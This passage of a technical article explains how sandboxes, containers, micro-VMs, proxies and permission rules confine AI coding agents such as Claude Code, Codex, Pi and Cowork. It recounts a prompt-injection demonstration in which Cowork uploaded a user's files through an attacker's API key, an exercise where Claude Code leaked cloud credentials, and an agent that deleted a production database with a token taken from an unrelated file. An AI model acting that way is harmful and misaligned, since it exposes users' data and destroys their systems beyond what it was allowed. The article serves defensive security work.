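Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta preview, uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap to run the whole harness under the same type of limits that would otherwise apply to one command. The user has to give the harness write access to the project and to Claude Code's settings folders, and network access to the model's provider, because it can't work without them.

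#### Containers

A container has its own files, usually a small Linux installation, and includes only the host files that the user shares with it. If a developer mounts one project folder, an agent in the container can't open `~/.ssh` on the host, because that folder isn't in the container. A command sandbox, by contrast, usually lets the agent read most of the disk by default, except what the user blocks.

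A plain container doesn't limit network access to listed destinations, but Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example development containers with firewalls that do. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can still steal anything inside the container, including the credentials Codex uses, and recommends running Codex there without its own sandbox only for trusted repositories.

Running one sandbox inside another can be difficult, because a container may forbid the operations bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a setting that weakens its inner sandbox so that it can start, and Anthropic advises using this setting only when the container already provides enough protection. If the container blocks Codex's sandbox, OpenAI suggests turning that sandbox off and relying on the container.

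#### gVisor and virtual machines

Every process in a container still makes system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape the container. *gVisor* handles the container's system calls in a separate program, which passes far fewer requests to the host. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on the claude.ai website, where many customers share the same servers. Wang and Zheng note that gVisor can slow software builds and be incompatible with some build tools.

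To escape a virtual machine, a program would have to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the machine, because a flaw in the kernel it can call would not be enough. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a micro-VM sandbox for macOS, notes that cloud providers use virtual machines to run customers' untrusted code. Prasakis considers containers weaker than micro-VMs but doesn't say the same of Seatbelt. Seatbelt also depends on the host's kernel, but it enforces a specific policy, so how it compares with a micro-VM depends on which attacks a user expects.

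For most developers, what they share with a virtual machine matters more than the strength of its kernel. A micro-VM with a writable mount of the home directory protects the developer's files less than a container that can access only the project. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company reports that its hypervisors, seccomp filters and gVisor have been dependable, and that the flaws were in components its own engineers built around them.

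An agent can also run in isolation on someone else's computer. Codex cloud runs each task in a container that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

### Whole agent or only its tools

Pi has no built-in permission checks, so its users depend on isolation more than most. Pi's documentation describes four ways to provide it:

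| Method | Where Pi runs | What the boundary covers | Where the model provider's key is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Docker | Container | Pi, its tools and its extensions | In the container, if the user passes it in |
| Docker Sandboxes | Micro-VM | Pi, its tools and its extensions | On the host |
| OpenShell | Local or remote sandbox | Pi, its tools and its extensions | Outside the sandbox, if the user sets up routing |
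| Gondolin extension | Host | Built-in tools and commands the user types with `!` | On the host, unless it is in an environment variable |

The first three methods isolate the whole agent, including its extensions. Gondolin isolates only the built-in tools, so a `bash` command runs in a virtual machine, but an upload tool from another extension normally runs on the host.

Tool-only isolation is convenient because Pi keeps its normal interface and its saved credentials can stay outside the virtual machine, but the user has to check where each new extension's tools run.

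#### Keeping the real key on the host

An agent needs a key to call its model provider, and putting that key in a container exposes it to every program there. Docker Sandboxes, a managed product, avoids this by giving the agent a fake key in the right format. The agent includes the fake key in its requests, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real one only in requests to the provider's address. A program that steals the fake key can't use it from another machine.

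Users can defeat this protection by accident. If someone runs Pi's `/login` command inside the sandbox, Pi stores a real credential there.

Gondolin can also tie a secret to a named host, such as a GitHub token that works only with `api.github.com`. However, Pi's example extension passes the host machine's environment variables into the virtual machine, so commands there can read any key in those variables. This exposure comes from how the extension uses the virtual machine, which still works as designed.

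Claude Code's command sandbox uses a version of the placeholder method called masking. On Linux, a command can read a file or variable containing a fake token, and the proxy replaces it with the real one in outgoing traffic. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, a feature Anthropic still calls experimental. On macOS, Claude Code can mask variables but blocks all access to credential files.

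#### A separate Docker inside the sandbox

ptgamr decided against a container because the project needed Docker. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a way to provide it without giving the agent control of the host's Docker. Each sandbox is a micro-VM with its own Docker Engine, so when the agent runs `docker compose up`, the new containers start inside the micro-VM. The agent even has administrator rights there, because the hypervisor provides the protection.

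Docker offers three ways to give the agent a project:

- With a *direct mount*, the agent edits the developer's own files, and changes appear on the host immediately.
- In *clone mode*, the agent can read the repository but works on a private copy, and the developer fetches the commits afterwards.
- In a *mountless* sandbox, the agent gets no project folder from the host.

Clone mode suits an unfamiliar agent or several agents working on one repository, since none of them can change the developer's copy. They can still read everything in that copy, including an untracked `.env` file, so developers who want to protect the passwords in it have to keep them somewhere else.

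NVIDIA's OpenShell combines the Linux mechanisms in one policy. According to NVIDIA, Landlock restricts file access, and the user can't change those limits after creating the sandbox. The user can change the network rules while it runs. When OpenShell runs on a remote machine, the developer's folder isn't mounted, so the developer copies files in and collects the results.

### Why Cowork moved the agent out of its virtual machine

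Many users of Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, can't read shell commands. Anthropic reasoned that asking them to approve a complicated `find` command would offer little protection, so it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement.

The first version therefore ran everything in a virtual machine, using Apple's virtualisation framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. The virtual machine could access only two of the user's folders, the one they had chosen and their `.claude` folder, and their credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The *agent loop*, which sends the conversation to the model and handles its tool calls, also ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user.

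The first version of Cowork had a security advantage over Claude Code. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and an injected prompt or a tired user can cause that process to make an exception. Cowork's first version had no outside process with the authority to make exceptions.

When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, the agent couldn't start if the machine failed to start, so it couldn't explain the problem to the user. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the machine crashes and help the user fix it.

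Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That is convincing for the code, but the host now runs a process that receives the model's requests. The boundary therefore also depends on that process never carrying out a request on the host that should run in the virtual machine. Pi with Gondolin depends on the same thing, and Pi's extensions show how easily a new tool can run on the host by mistake.

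Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, so its isolation no longer protects against them. The servers were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, they broke when its software changed, and some had to contact programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without deletion. With the last option, an agent can add a report to a folder of contracts but can't delete the contracts. A permission rule on `rm` serves a similar purpose, but it depends on recognising the command.

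### What would have stopped the February 2026 leak

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee ran a colleague's harmful prompt, and Claude Code leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have leaked them too.

A permission prompt probably would not have helped, because the employee answering it had already agreed to the task. The remaining protections are the two limits Anthropic recommended, one on which files the agent can access and one on where it can send data.

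Not every sandbox has both limits by default. The documented settings suggest what a shell command carrying out those instructions could do in each of these setups:

| Setup | Read the credentials file | Send it to a new address |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox off | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code, default sandbox in Manual mode | Yes | Only if the user approves the host |
| Claude Code, sandbox with a `Read` denial on the file and a strict allowlist | No | No |
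| Codex, `workspace-write` | Yes, unless a profile denies it | Only if a person or reviewer approves |
| Plain container with only the project mounted | No, the file isn't there | Yes, unless there is a firewall |
| Cowork's virtual machine | No, the file isn't mounted | Only to permitted destinations |

With Claude Code's default sandbox, whether the file leaks depends on whether the user approves a connection to an unfamiliar host. That user is the employee who has just pasted in the prompt, and the host may look like part of the setup. Turning on a sandbox therefore isn't enough to prevent this leak. The developer also has to block access to the file, limit connections to a fixed list of hosts, or preferably do both.

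The `Read` denial is important in the third setup because it covers Claude Code's built-in Read tool as well as sandboxed commands.

After the exercise, researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked up the instructions.

### What isolation costs

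Wang and Zheng measured start-up times on a Linux machine with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds to run in Sandlock, roughly 5 more than without isolation. In Docker, it took roughly a quarter of a second, about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. These times are medians of 20 runs.

They also give approximate start-up times for methods they didn't test: 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker micro-VMs, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. These figures show the order of magnitude but are too rough for choosing between similar products. Gondolin's developers say only that their virtual machines start in under a second.

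At a quarter of a second per start, an agent that starts a new container for each of 50 commands spends about 13 seconds waiting, while an agent that runs in one container for the whole session waits only once. Start-up time is therefore a good reason to use a light sandbox for individual commands, but a weak reason not to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

Isolation can also slow execution for the whole session. In Wang and Zheng's test with the Redis database, Sandlock's throughput was about the same as without isolation, while Docker's was about 76% of that. Redis was handling many small network requests, which is unlike compiling a program, so the Docker result is a poor guide to how much builds would slow down. The evaluation is preliminary, and Wang works for the company behind Sandlock.

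Checking network traffic also takes time. When Sandlock's supervisor handled each message, a short exchange between two local programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. A call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second, so an extra 35 microseconds would not be noticeable there.

Sharing files with the host slows a virtual machine's file access, because each read has to cross the boundary between them. Docker's *Architecture* explains that Docker Sandboxes caches recently read files in memory on the host side to speed up commands that examine many files, such as `git status`.

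Much of the delay in hosted sandboxes comes from preparing the environment. *Readie* (2026) describes long start-up times while sandboxes load libraries and datasets. Its system starts each script from a saved snapshot that contains most of what the script needs. In a test on 15,000 scripts, the system reduced both the start-up delay and the total running time.

#### The cost in people's time

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. These figures are only a rough signal, because Prasakis recruited through a professional network, a start-up community and university forums, and about a third of the respondents worked in security. A less security-minded group might use sandboxes even less.

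The 33 people who had used a sandbox complained mostly about everyday inconvenience. Eight had trouble with ports and networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

Prasakis then checked whether five micro-VM products had built-in features for these problems. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 of the 23 tests, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis wrote SideKernel and chose the tests, so its score isn't independent evidence. The tests also checked only whether a feature existed, not how easy it was to use.

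Of the people who weren't using a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Better file sharing won't get people to use a sandbox if they have never thought about one. Codex and Zed protect these users by turning the sandbox on by default, while Claude Code users still have to turn it on themselves.

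## What isolation leaves exposed

A sandbox that works as designed still lets the agent use everything the developer has put inside it. If a container has write access to a project and holds a token for a cloud service, the agent can ruin the project and misuse the token without escaping the container. Isolation limits what a process can reach, but it can't block only the deletions the developer doesn't want.

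Prasakis describes two boundaries. The one between the sandbox and the host protects files the user hasn't mounted. The one between the sandbox and the network protects mounted data from theft and other people's machines from the agent. Prasakis assumes that a hostile agent has full control inside the sandbox, so neither boundary stops it from changing or deleting a project mounted with write access. Sandbox software also occasionally has flaws that let a program escape, so users should install updates promptly.

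### Files and credentials inside the boundary

Docker says that with a direct mount, "there is no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem." A developer can use git to undo damage to committed files, but not to uncommitted work or untracked files.

A mounted folder can also expose files outside it. A *hard link* is a second name for the same file, and unlike a symbolic link it has no target path to check. If a file in the workspace is a hard link to one outside it, an agent in a Docker sandbox can read and change the outside file through its name in the workspace. Programs in the sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check what they are about to paste.

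Credentials often enter a sandbox as environment variables, which every program there can read. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit all of the parent process's variables, including tokens, according to *Claude Code Sandboxing*. The software blog Arrange Act Assert reports that since version 2.1.187, users can list credential files that commands may not read and variables that Claude Code should remove before running each command.

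Mounting the host's configuration folder, `~/.pi/agent`, in a container exposes the user's credentials, settings, extensions and past sessions, according to Pi's documentation. If the mount is writable, code in the container could also add an extension to the folder, which would run outside the container the next time the user started Pi on the host. Pi's Docker example avoids this by keeping the container's settings in a separate volume.

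Keeping a key outside the sandbox stops code inside from copying it, but not necessarily from using it. By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards the user's SSH agent, a program that holds private login keys and signs requests with them. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request signatures from the SSH agent. While the sandbox runs, a malicious build script can therefore log in to any server that accepts one of the keys and that the network policy permits.

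A key with narrower permissions limits what anyone can do with it, including a thief. When a company runs OpenAI's agents in its own environment, OpenAI tells it to keep the application's key separate and give the environment a key that can only connect environments. Someone who steals the environment's key can't use it for anything else.

### Tools that run outside the boundary

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox is effective only if it mediates all relevant effects. The paper's example is IronClaw, an AI agent that runs tools in a restricted WebAssembly environment when it calls them directly but not when it calls them through an MCP server.

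Connectors often fall outside the isolation. Local MCP servers registered through Docker's gateway run on the host, and if one starts a container, it uses the host's Docker rather than the sandbox's. Remote servers can be outside the user's network controls. For example, OpenAI's service connects to remote MCP servers itself, so a firewall around the user's environment has no effect on what the agent sends them.

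Parts of an editor can also remain outside the sandbox. Zed sandboxes the agent's terminal and fetch tools, but not its file-editing tool, extensions, the built-in git client or ordinary terminal tabs. It also doesn't sandbox *language servers*, the programs that analyse code so that an editor can mark errors and suggest completions. Claude Code's computer-use feature, which lets the model control on-screen applications, runs on the user's actual desktop, where Anthropic relies on a permission prompt for each application.

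### A leak through a permitted domain

Cowork ran its agent in a virtual machine that could contact only a short list of domains. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the list was meant to protect users from data theft. Two days after Cowork launched in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could steal files using only domains on the list.

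In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file that contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the attacker's key to upload one of the user's documents to Anthropic's file storage, so the document arrived in the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic checked only the destination. It allowed the request to `api.anthropic.com`, which has to be on the allowlist because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic said the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox "worked perfectly."

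PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger found the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in a separate test it also got the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records.

Anthropic fixed the weakness by checking a request's credentials as well as its destination. A second proxy now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the attacker's behalf.

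Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program. But the agent's code runs in the same machine. Anthropic says only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained full administrator rights there, and a proxy inside the machine is presumably not one of them.

Docker's proxy may give similar protection as a side effect. Docker says the proxy overwrites the authentication header before forwarding requests to services whose keys it manages. If malicious code tried to upload a file with an attacker's key, the file should then end up in the user's own account.

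#### What a domain permits

Anthropic now considers an entry on a domain allowlist a "capability grant". An agent that is allowed to contact a domain can use every function it offers, including ones the user has never heard of. For example, allowing `github.com` for downloads also allows uploads to any GitHub account the agent has a key for.

Default lists of allowed domains are often broad. Docker's includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models, as Docker's *Security model* acknowledges. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list for Codex's cloud version with about 70 domains for downloading software, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. Users can't always remove the provider's own domains. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot coding agent always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub.

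Codex's cloud version also lets users limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information rather than upload or change it. This makes large leaks harder, but a GET request could still carry a password in the web address. Cowork couldn't have used this limit for Anthropic's API, because the product has to send the user's conversation there.

A proxy usually has to decrypt traffic to check more than its destination. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic by default and relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to give a false name and reach a host that isn't on the allowed list. It recommends a decrypting proxy for anyone who needs a stronger guarantee, but this requires installing a security certificate in the agent's environment.

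### Files that run after the session

An agent confined to a project can still write a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs. The kernel permits the write because the file is in the workspace. When the developer builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the build tool runs the file with the developer's full permissions.

Code may run outside the sandbox without the developer typing a command. Zed notes that the usual language server for Rust builds and runs some of a project's code to analyse it, and does so outside Zed's sandbox. Some terminal prompts run git every time they appear, and git can run programs named in a repository's settings.

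An injected instruction can also affect later sessions if it gets into `CLAUDE.md` or a product's saved memory, because the agent loads these at the start of each session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

Making sensitive files read-only removes some of these routes. Zed makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, but the agent can create another repository inside the project and control that repository's settings. Build files can't be read-only, since editing them is often part of the task.

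Reviewing the agent's changes can catch problems that isolation doesn't prevent. Docker advises developers to treat files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and to read them before running anything. Anthropic suggests an *overlay filesystem* for changes that shouldn't reach the project until someone has read them. It stores the agent's writes in a separate layer that the developer can inspect, apply or discard. Docker's clone mode serves the same purpose. Either method helps only if the developer reviews the new files before an editor or build tool opens them. Zed also suggests turning off language servers that run project code.

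Building and testing inside the sandbox protects better during development, because the new code has only the sandbox's access. Opening the running program in a browser on the host is less convenient, however, and ports and networking were among the most common complaints in Prasakis's survey. The sandbox also protects only the developer's machine. Once the team releases the software, the agent's code runs on servers or customers' computers, so someone still has to review it.

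### What security teams can no longer observe

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps out security software on the host, which can detect only that a virtual machine is running.

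Anthropic's first remedy was to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream of events, including tool calls and approval decisions, that customers can send to their own security tools. The stream is available on Team and Enterprise plans and starts only after an administrator sets a destination. Current desktop versions leave out prompt text and tool inputs unless the customer chooses to include them.

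Enterprise customers can also retrieve full session transcripts through a beta feature announced in Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The feature doesn't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through other companies' cloud platforms.

These records restore only part of what the security team lost. They cover the agent's tool calls, not the processes that endpoint software monitors, so they may not show what a script did after the agent started it. Anthropic also warns that when an injected instruction leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call.

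Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Cowork's first version, for example, had start-up failures because of it. A company that requires Claude Code's sandbox has to turn off the fallback to unsandboxed commands and accept that a missing package may stop people from working.

### Remote services and valid tokens

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It then searched the code for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

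OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account and says the company later recovered all the data. Railway's server carried out the deletion because the request had a valid token, as it would have for a deployment script.

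A sandbox on the developer's laptop might not have prevented this. Mounting only the project wouldn't have helped if the token was in the project's code, as the news report suggests. A network limit would have stopped the request only if it blocked access to Railway, which an agent managing a staging environment there may need.

A narrower token would have been more reliable. Abdelwahab lists the types that Railway offers:

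| Token | What it can reach | Could it delete a production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the user's account, across all workspaces | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project | One project | Yes, if production is in that project |
| Project, limited to staging | One environment | No |
| OAuth | Whatever the user grants to an outside application | Only if the user grants it |

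The token the agent found had account-wide access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design encouraged this, because the site didn't make clear which type of token to pick and the easiest choice gave far more access than the work required.

The service can also make mistakes reversible. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. After the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the company had extended the delay to the API. The delay protects customers from mistaken deletions by an agent, a script or a person, but it doesn't help with leaks, which can't be undone.

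Some services limit what an agent can do with a resource as well as which resources it can reach. When Claude Code runs on the web, a proxy outside the sandbox handles git requests. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after checking the request, including whether a push goes to the configured branch. The agent can save its work but can't overwrite the main branch.

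Even a narrow token can permit actions the user doesn't want. An agent tasked with deleting old volumes in a staging environment could use the same token to delete one that a colleague is testing. An ask rule on a connector's deletion tool gives someone a chance to stop that deletion, as long as the agent can't reach the service another way, such as with a token stored in a file.

The prompt also has to identify what the agent is about to delete. The request in the PocketOS case named the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer who saw it in a prompt would have had to look up the string to learn that it meant the production database.

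## Products that combine rules with isolation, compared on one task

Codex, Claude Code and Zed each have permission rules and a sandbox. A rule decides whether a command runs when there is no sandbox, but with one, the same rule may decide where the command runs, or which files and hosts every other command can reach. A developer who moves between products can therefore get very different results from the same rule.

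### What a rule does once there is a sandbox

With its usual settings, Codex runs routine commands inside the sandbox without a prompt. A command that matches an allow rule also runs without a prompt, but outside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's documentation (March 2026), which calls rules experimental. Suppose a developer used to Claude Code's Manual mode allows `npm test` in Codex to avoid interruptions. Codex was already running the tests without a prompt, so the rule only removes the limits on what they can write and where they can connect.

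Codex may also suggest such a rule when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully.

In Claude Code, an allowed command normally still runs inside the sandbox. The table compares the two products with Claude Code's sandbox on, in its default auto-allow mode.

| Rule for a shell command | Codex, `workspace-write` | Claude Code, sandbox on |
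|---|---|---|
| None | Runs inside the sandbox | Usually runs inside, without a prompt |
| Allow | Runs outside the sandbox | Runs inside, and a retry outside needs no prompt |
| Ask, for one command | Prompts before running it outside | Prompts, then runs it inside |
| Ask, for the whole shell | Has no such rule | Has no effect on sandboxed commands, except in plan mode |
| Deny | Refuses | Refuses |

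Auto-allow mode applies even in Manual mode, so a sandboxed `sed` command can change a project file without a prompt, while the same change through the built-in edit tool would require approval. A user who wants to approve every retry outside the sandbox can add an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which matches the input that requests such a retry. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation (October 2026), this rule takes precedence over a matching allow rule.

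#### Rules that become sandbox limits

Claude Code also merges its `Edit` rules, `Read` denials and the host names in its `WebFetch` rules with the sandbox's own settings. When the sandbox is on, a `Read` denial therefore also applies to scripts, which could otherwise ignore it.

The merge can also loosen the sandbox. If a developer allows `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` so that the agent can read documentation there, sandboxed scripts can also connect to that host, and they can send data as well as fetch it. A plain `WebFetch` rule lets the agent fetch any page, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't change the sandbox's list of hosts.

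Sandbox settings, however, don't restrict the built-in tools. An entry in `denyRead` doesn't stop the Read tool, and `allowedDomains` doesn't limit `WebFetch`. A `Read` deny rule is therefore the safer way to protect a file.

The two kinds of setting even use different path syntax. In a sandbox list, unlike in an `Edit` rule, `/tmp/build` is an absolute path.

#### When a failed match is safe

Some tools can't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users can list them in `excludedCommands` to run them outside it. The harness matches these entries against the text of a command. Text matching is an unreliable way to prevent an action, but here a command that doesn't match stays in the sandbox, where it may fail but can't do more than the sandbox permits. For example, if a user excludes `docker compose *`, a script that starts Docker internally doesn't match. Neither does `npm ci && docker compose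 build`, because every command in the line has to match.

Codex's allow rules fail in the same way. In either product, the danger is a pattern that is too broad, such as one that lets any Python program run outside the sandbox.

#### Asking for access instead of a command

When the agent in Zed asks for more access, the user sees which privileges it wants and a reason for the request, according to Zed's announcement of the feature in version 1.14. The user might grant write access to one more folder while the other limits stay in force. In Codex, by contrast, a command approved under a "prompt" rule runs entirely outside the sandbox.

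A named folder is also easier to judge than a long command. The agent's stated reason deserves less trust, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction may give a plausible but false one. Whatever the reason, Zed doesn't let the agent ask for write access to `.git`.

### Opposite precedences in Claude Code

A denial in Claude Code's managed settings is final, but the sandbox's allow and deny lists for reading files have never worked this way. In documentation from May 2026, Anthropic said that `allowRead` takes precedence over `denyRead`. By October, the entry with the narrower path took precedence instead.

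The sandbox needs exceptions because projects usually sit inside the home folder. A developer may want to block the home folder but leave the project readable, and deny-first evaluation can't express that. The table shows how the same pairs of entries work under permission rules and under the two versions of the sandbox's lists, based on a literal reading of the May wording.

| Denied | Allowed | File the agent wants | Permission rules | Sandbox, May 2026 | Sandbox, October 2026 |
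|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home folder | Project inside it | A project file | Blocked | Readable | Readable |
| `~/.ssh` | Home folder | A login key in `~/.ssh` | Blocked | Readable | Blocked |
| `~/.ssh` | `~/.ssh/config` | `~/.ssh/config` | Blocked | Readable | Readable |

The change removed the worst case, in which a broad permission could cancel a specific denial. Users can still reopen part of a denied folder by allowing a narrower path inside it. Claude Code merges the lists from all settings files, so users can do this even when an administrator blocked the folder.

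The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (August 2026) warns staff about this difference and tells them to use a permission denial for any path that Claude should never touch, because users can widen the sandbox's read access. The guide describes the older precedence, but its advice still holds for the built-in file tools. For sandboxed commands, administrators can set `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore `allowRead` entries from anyone else.

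### What the 84% fall in prompts measures

In October 2025, Anthropic said that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% "in our internal usage". It gave no sample size, period or method. Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026, again without those details.

Auto-allow mode stops asking about most commands that run in the sandbox, so a large fall in prompts is almost automatic. The figure mainly shows that most of the prompts Anthropic's staff used to see were for such commands. Developers whose work depends on Docker or many outside hosts would probably see a smaller fall.

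Counting prompts also says nothing about safety by itself. Turning off nearly all prompts with `bypassPermissions` would produce a larger reduction and no protection.

Anthropic hasn't reported whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. If users behave like Anthropic's professional testers, who approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, fewer prompts would help only somewhat.

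The figure also doesn't include the work of maintaining a sandbox. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration. A developer who sees fewer prompts may spend some of the saved time diagnosing sandbox failures, such as a build tool that can't write to its cache.

### One task in five set-ups

Suppose an agent has to update a dependency, run the tests and push the result to a branch. It sends four commands:

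1. `npm install express@latest`
2. `npm test`
3. `git commit -am "Update express"`
4. `git push origin update-express`

During the task, a clean-up script in the test suite deletes `~/Documents/archive`, a folder outside the project, because the script contains a wrong path. The agent also tries to read `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds the developer's cloud keys, while it investigates a test. Because some limits depend on how a program opens a file, the comparison also covers a test script that itself opens the credentials file.

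The results depend on these assumptions:

- The project is a git repository in the developer's home folder, on Linux or macOS. The new branch already exists, and git has everything it needs to make a commit.
- The developer approves the four commands if asked, but no other request. The tests need no network access.
- Claude Code is in Manual mode with its sandbox off and no hooks or mods. Its rules allow `Bash(npm test *)` and deny `Read(~/.aws/**)`.
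- OpenCode V2 runs its `build` agent with no added rules or policies.
- Codex uses `workspace-write` with the `on-request` approval policy. It has no rules or custom profile, and the developer answers its prompts.
- Pi has no extensions. The container follows Pi's plain Docker example, which mounts the project, passes in the model provider's key and keeps Pi's settings in a separate volume. It has no firewall and no git credentials.

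| | Claude Code, rules only | OpenCode V2 | Codex | Pi on the host | Pi in a container |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the update | Prompts | Runs | Prompts | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Runs | Runs | Runs in the sandbox | Runs | Runs |
| Commit | Prompts | Runs | Prompts | Runs | Runs |
| Push | Prompts | Runs | Prompts | Runs | Fails |
| Test script deletes the outside folder | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked | Succeeds | Folder isn't there |
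| Agent opens the credentials file by name | Refused | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | File isn't there |
| Test script opens the credentials file | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | File isn't there |

#### Where each result comes from

Claude Code prompts the developer before the installation, the commit and the push, because no rule covers them and none is a read-only command. The allowed tests run with the developer's full rights, so the script can delete the folder and open the credentials file despite the `Read` denial. The denial does stop the agent from opening the file by name, but the developer had to write that rule. As the University of Vermont points out, Claude Code starts with no file restrictions configured.

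OpenCode's default rules prompt only for `.env` files, so nothing in the task raises a prompt.

Codex prompts for the installation and the push because both need the network. It also prompts for the commit because committing writes to `.git`, which stays read-only, as Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Permission Profiles*. The sandbox blocks the deletion outside the workspace. It permits both reads of the credentials file because no profile denies them.

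The test script can't send the keys anywhere from Codex's sandbox. But if the agent itself opens the file, the harness adds the contents to the conversation and sends them to the model's provider.

When Pi runs on the host, nothing stops any step, including both mishaps. The container has neither the archive folder nor the credentials file, but a faulty script there could still damage the project or the volume that holds Pi's settings and past sessions, and it could read the model provider's key.

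The push fails because the container has no login for the git server. The developer could pass one in, but every script in the container could then read it. Pushing from the host avoids this, but the developer should first check the project's git hooks, which code in the container could have changed.

#### Prompts and protection

Claude Code and Codex raise the same three prompts in this task. But between prompts, Claude Code's rules let the test script delete the folder, while Codex's sandbox blocks the deletion.

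That advantage depends on where the bad code is. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation. If that script contained the deletion, and the developer approved running the installation outside Codex's sandbox, it would delete the folder before the tests started. The script would also delete the folder in Claude Code, OpenCode and Pi on the host. Of the five set-ups, only the container would protect the folder.

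A Codex user could instead set `network_access = true`, so that the installation can download packages from inside the sandbox. The write limits would then apply to the installation script too, although npm might need permission to write to its cache. However, any sandboxed command could send the credentials file to any address. A profile that denies reading `~/.aws` would protect this file.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox would block the deletion and extend the `Read` denial to the test script. But the existing allow rule for `npm test` could undo much of this. If the tests fail because the clean-up script was blocked, Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox. The allow rule approves the retry without a prompt, and the script then deletes the folder and can read the credentials. With auto-allow on, sandboxed tests don't need the rule to run without a prompt, so the developer should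 delete it or turn off unsandboxed retries.

### Written instructions compared with an enforced gate

A developer could also just tell the agent in a project file not to read credentials or touch anything outside the project. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested the effect of such a file on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run.

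The rules file contained 278 words of instructions for the model, not permission rules that a harness enforces. The agents worked on small repositories with no file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Permission prompts and Codex's sandbox were off throughout.

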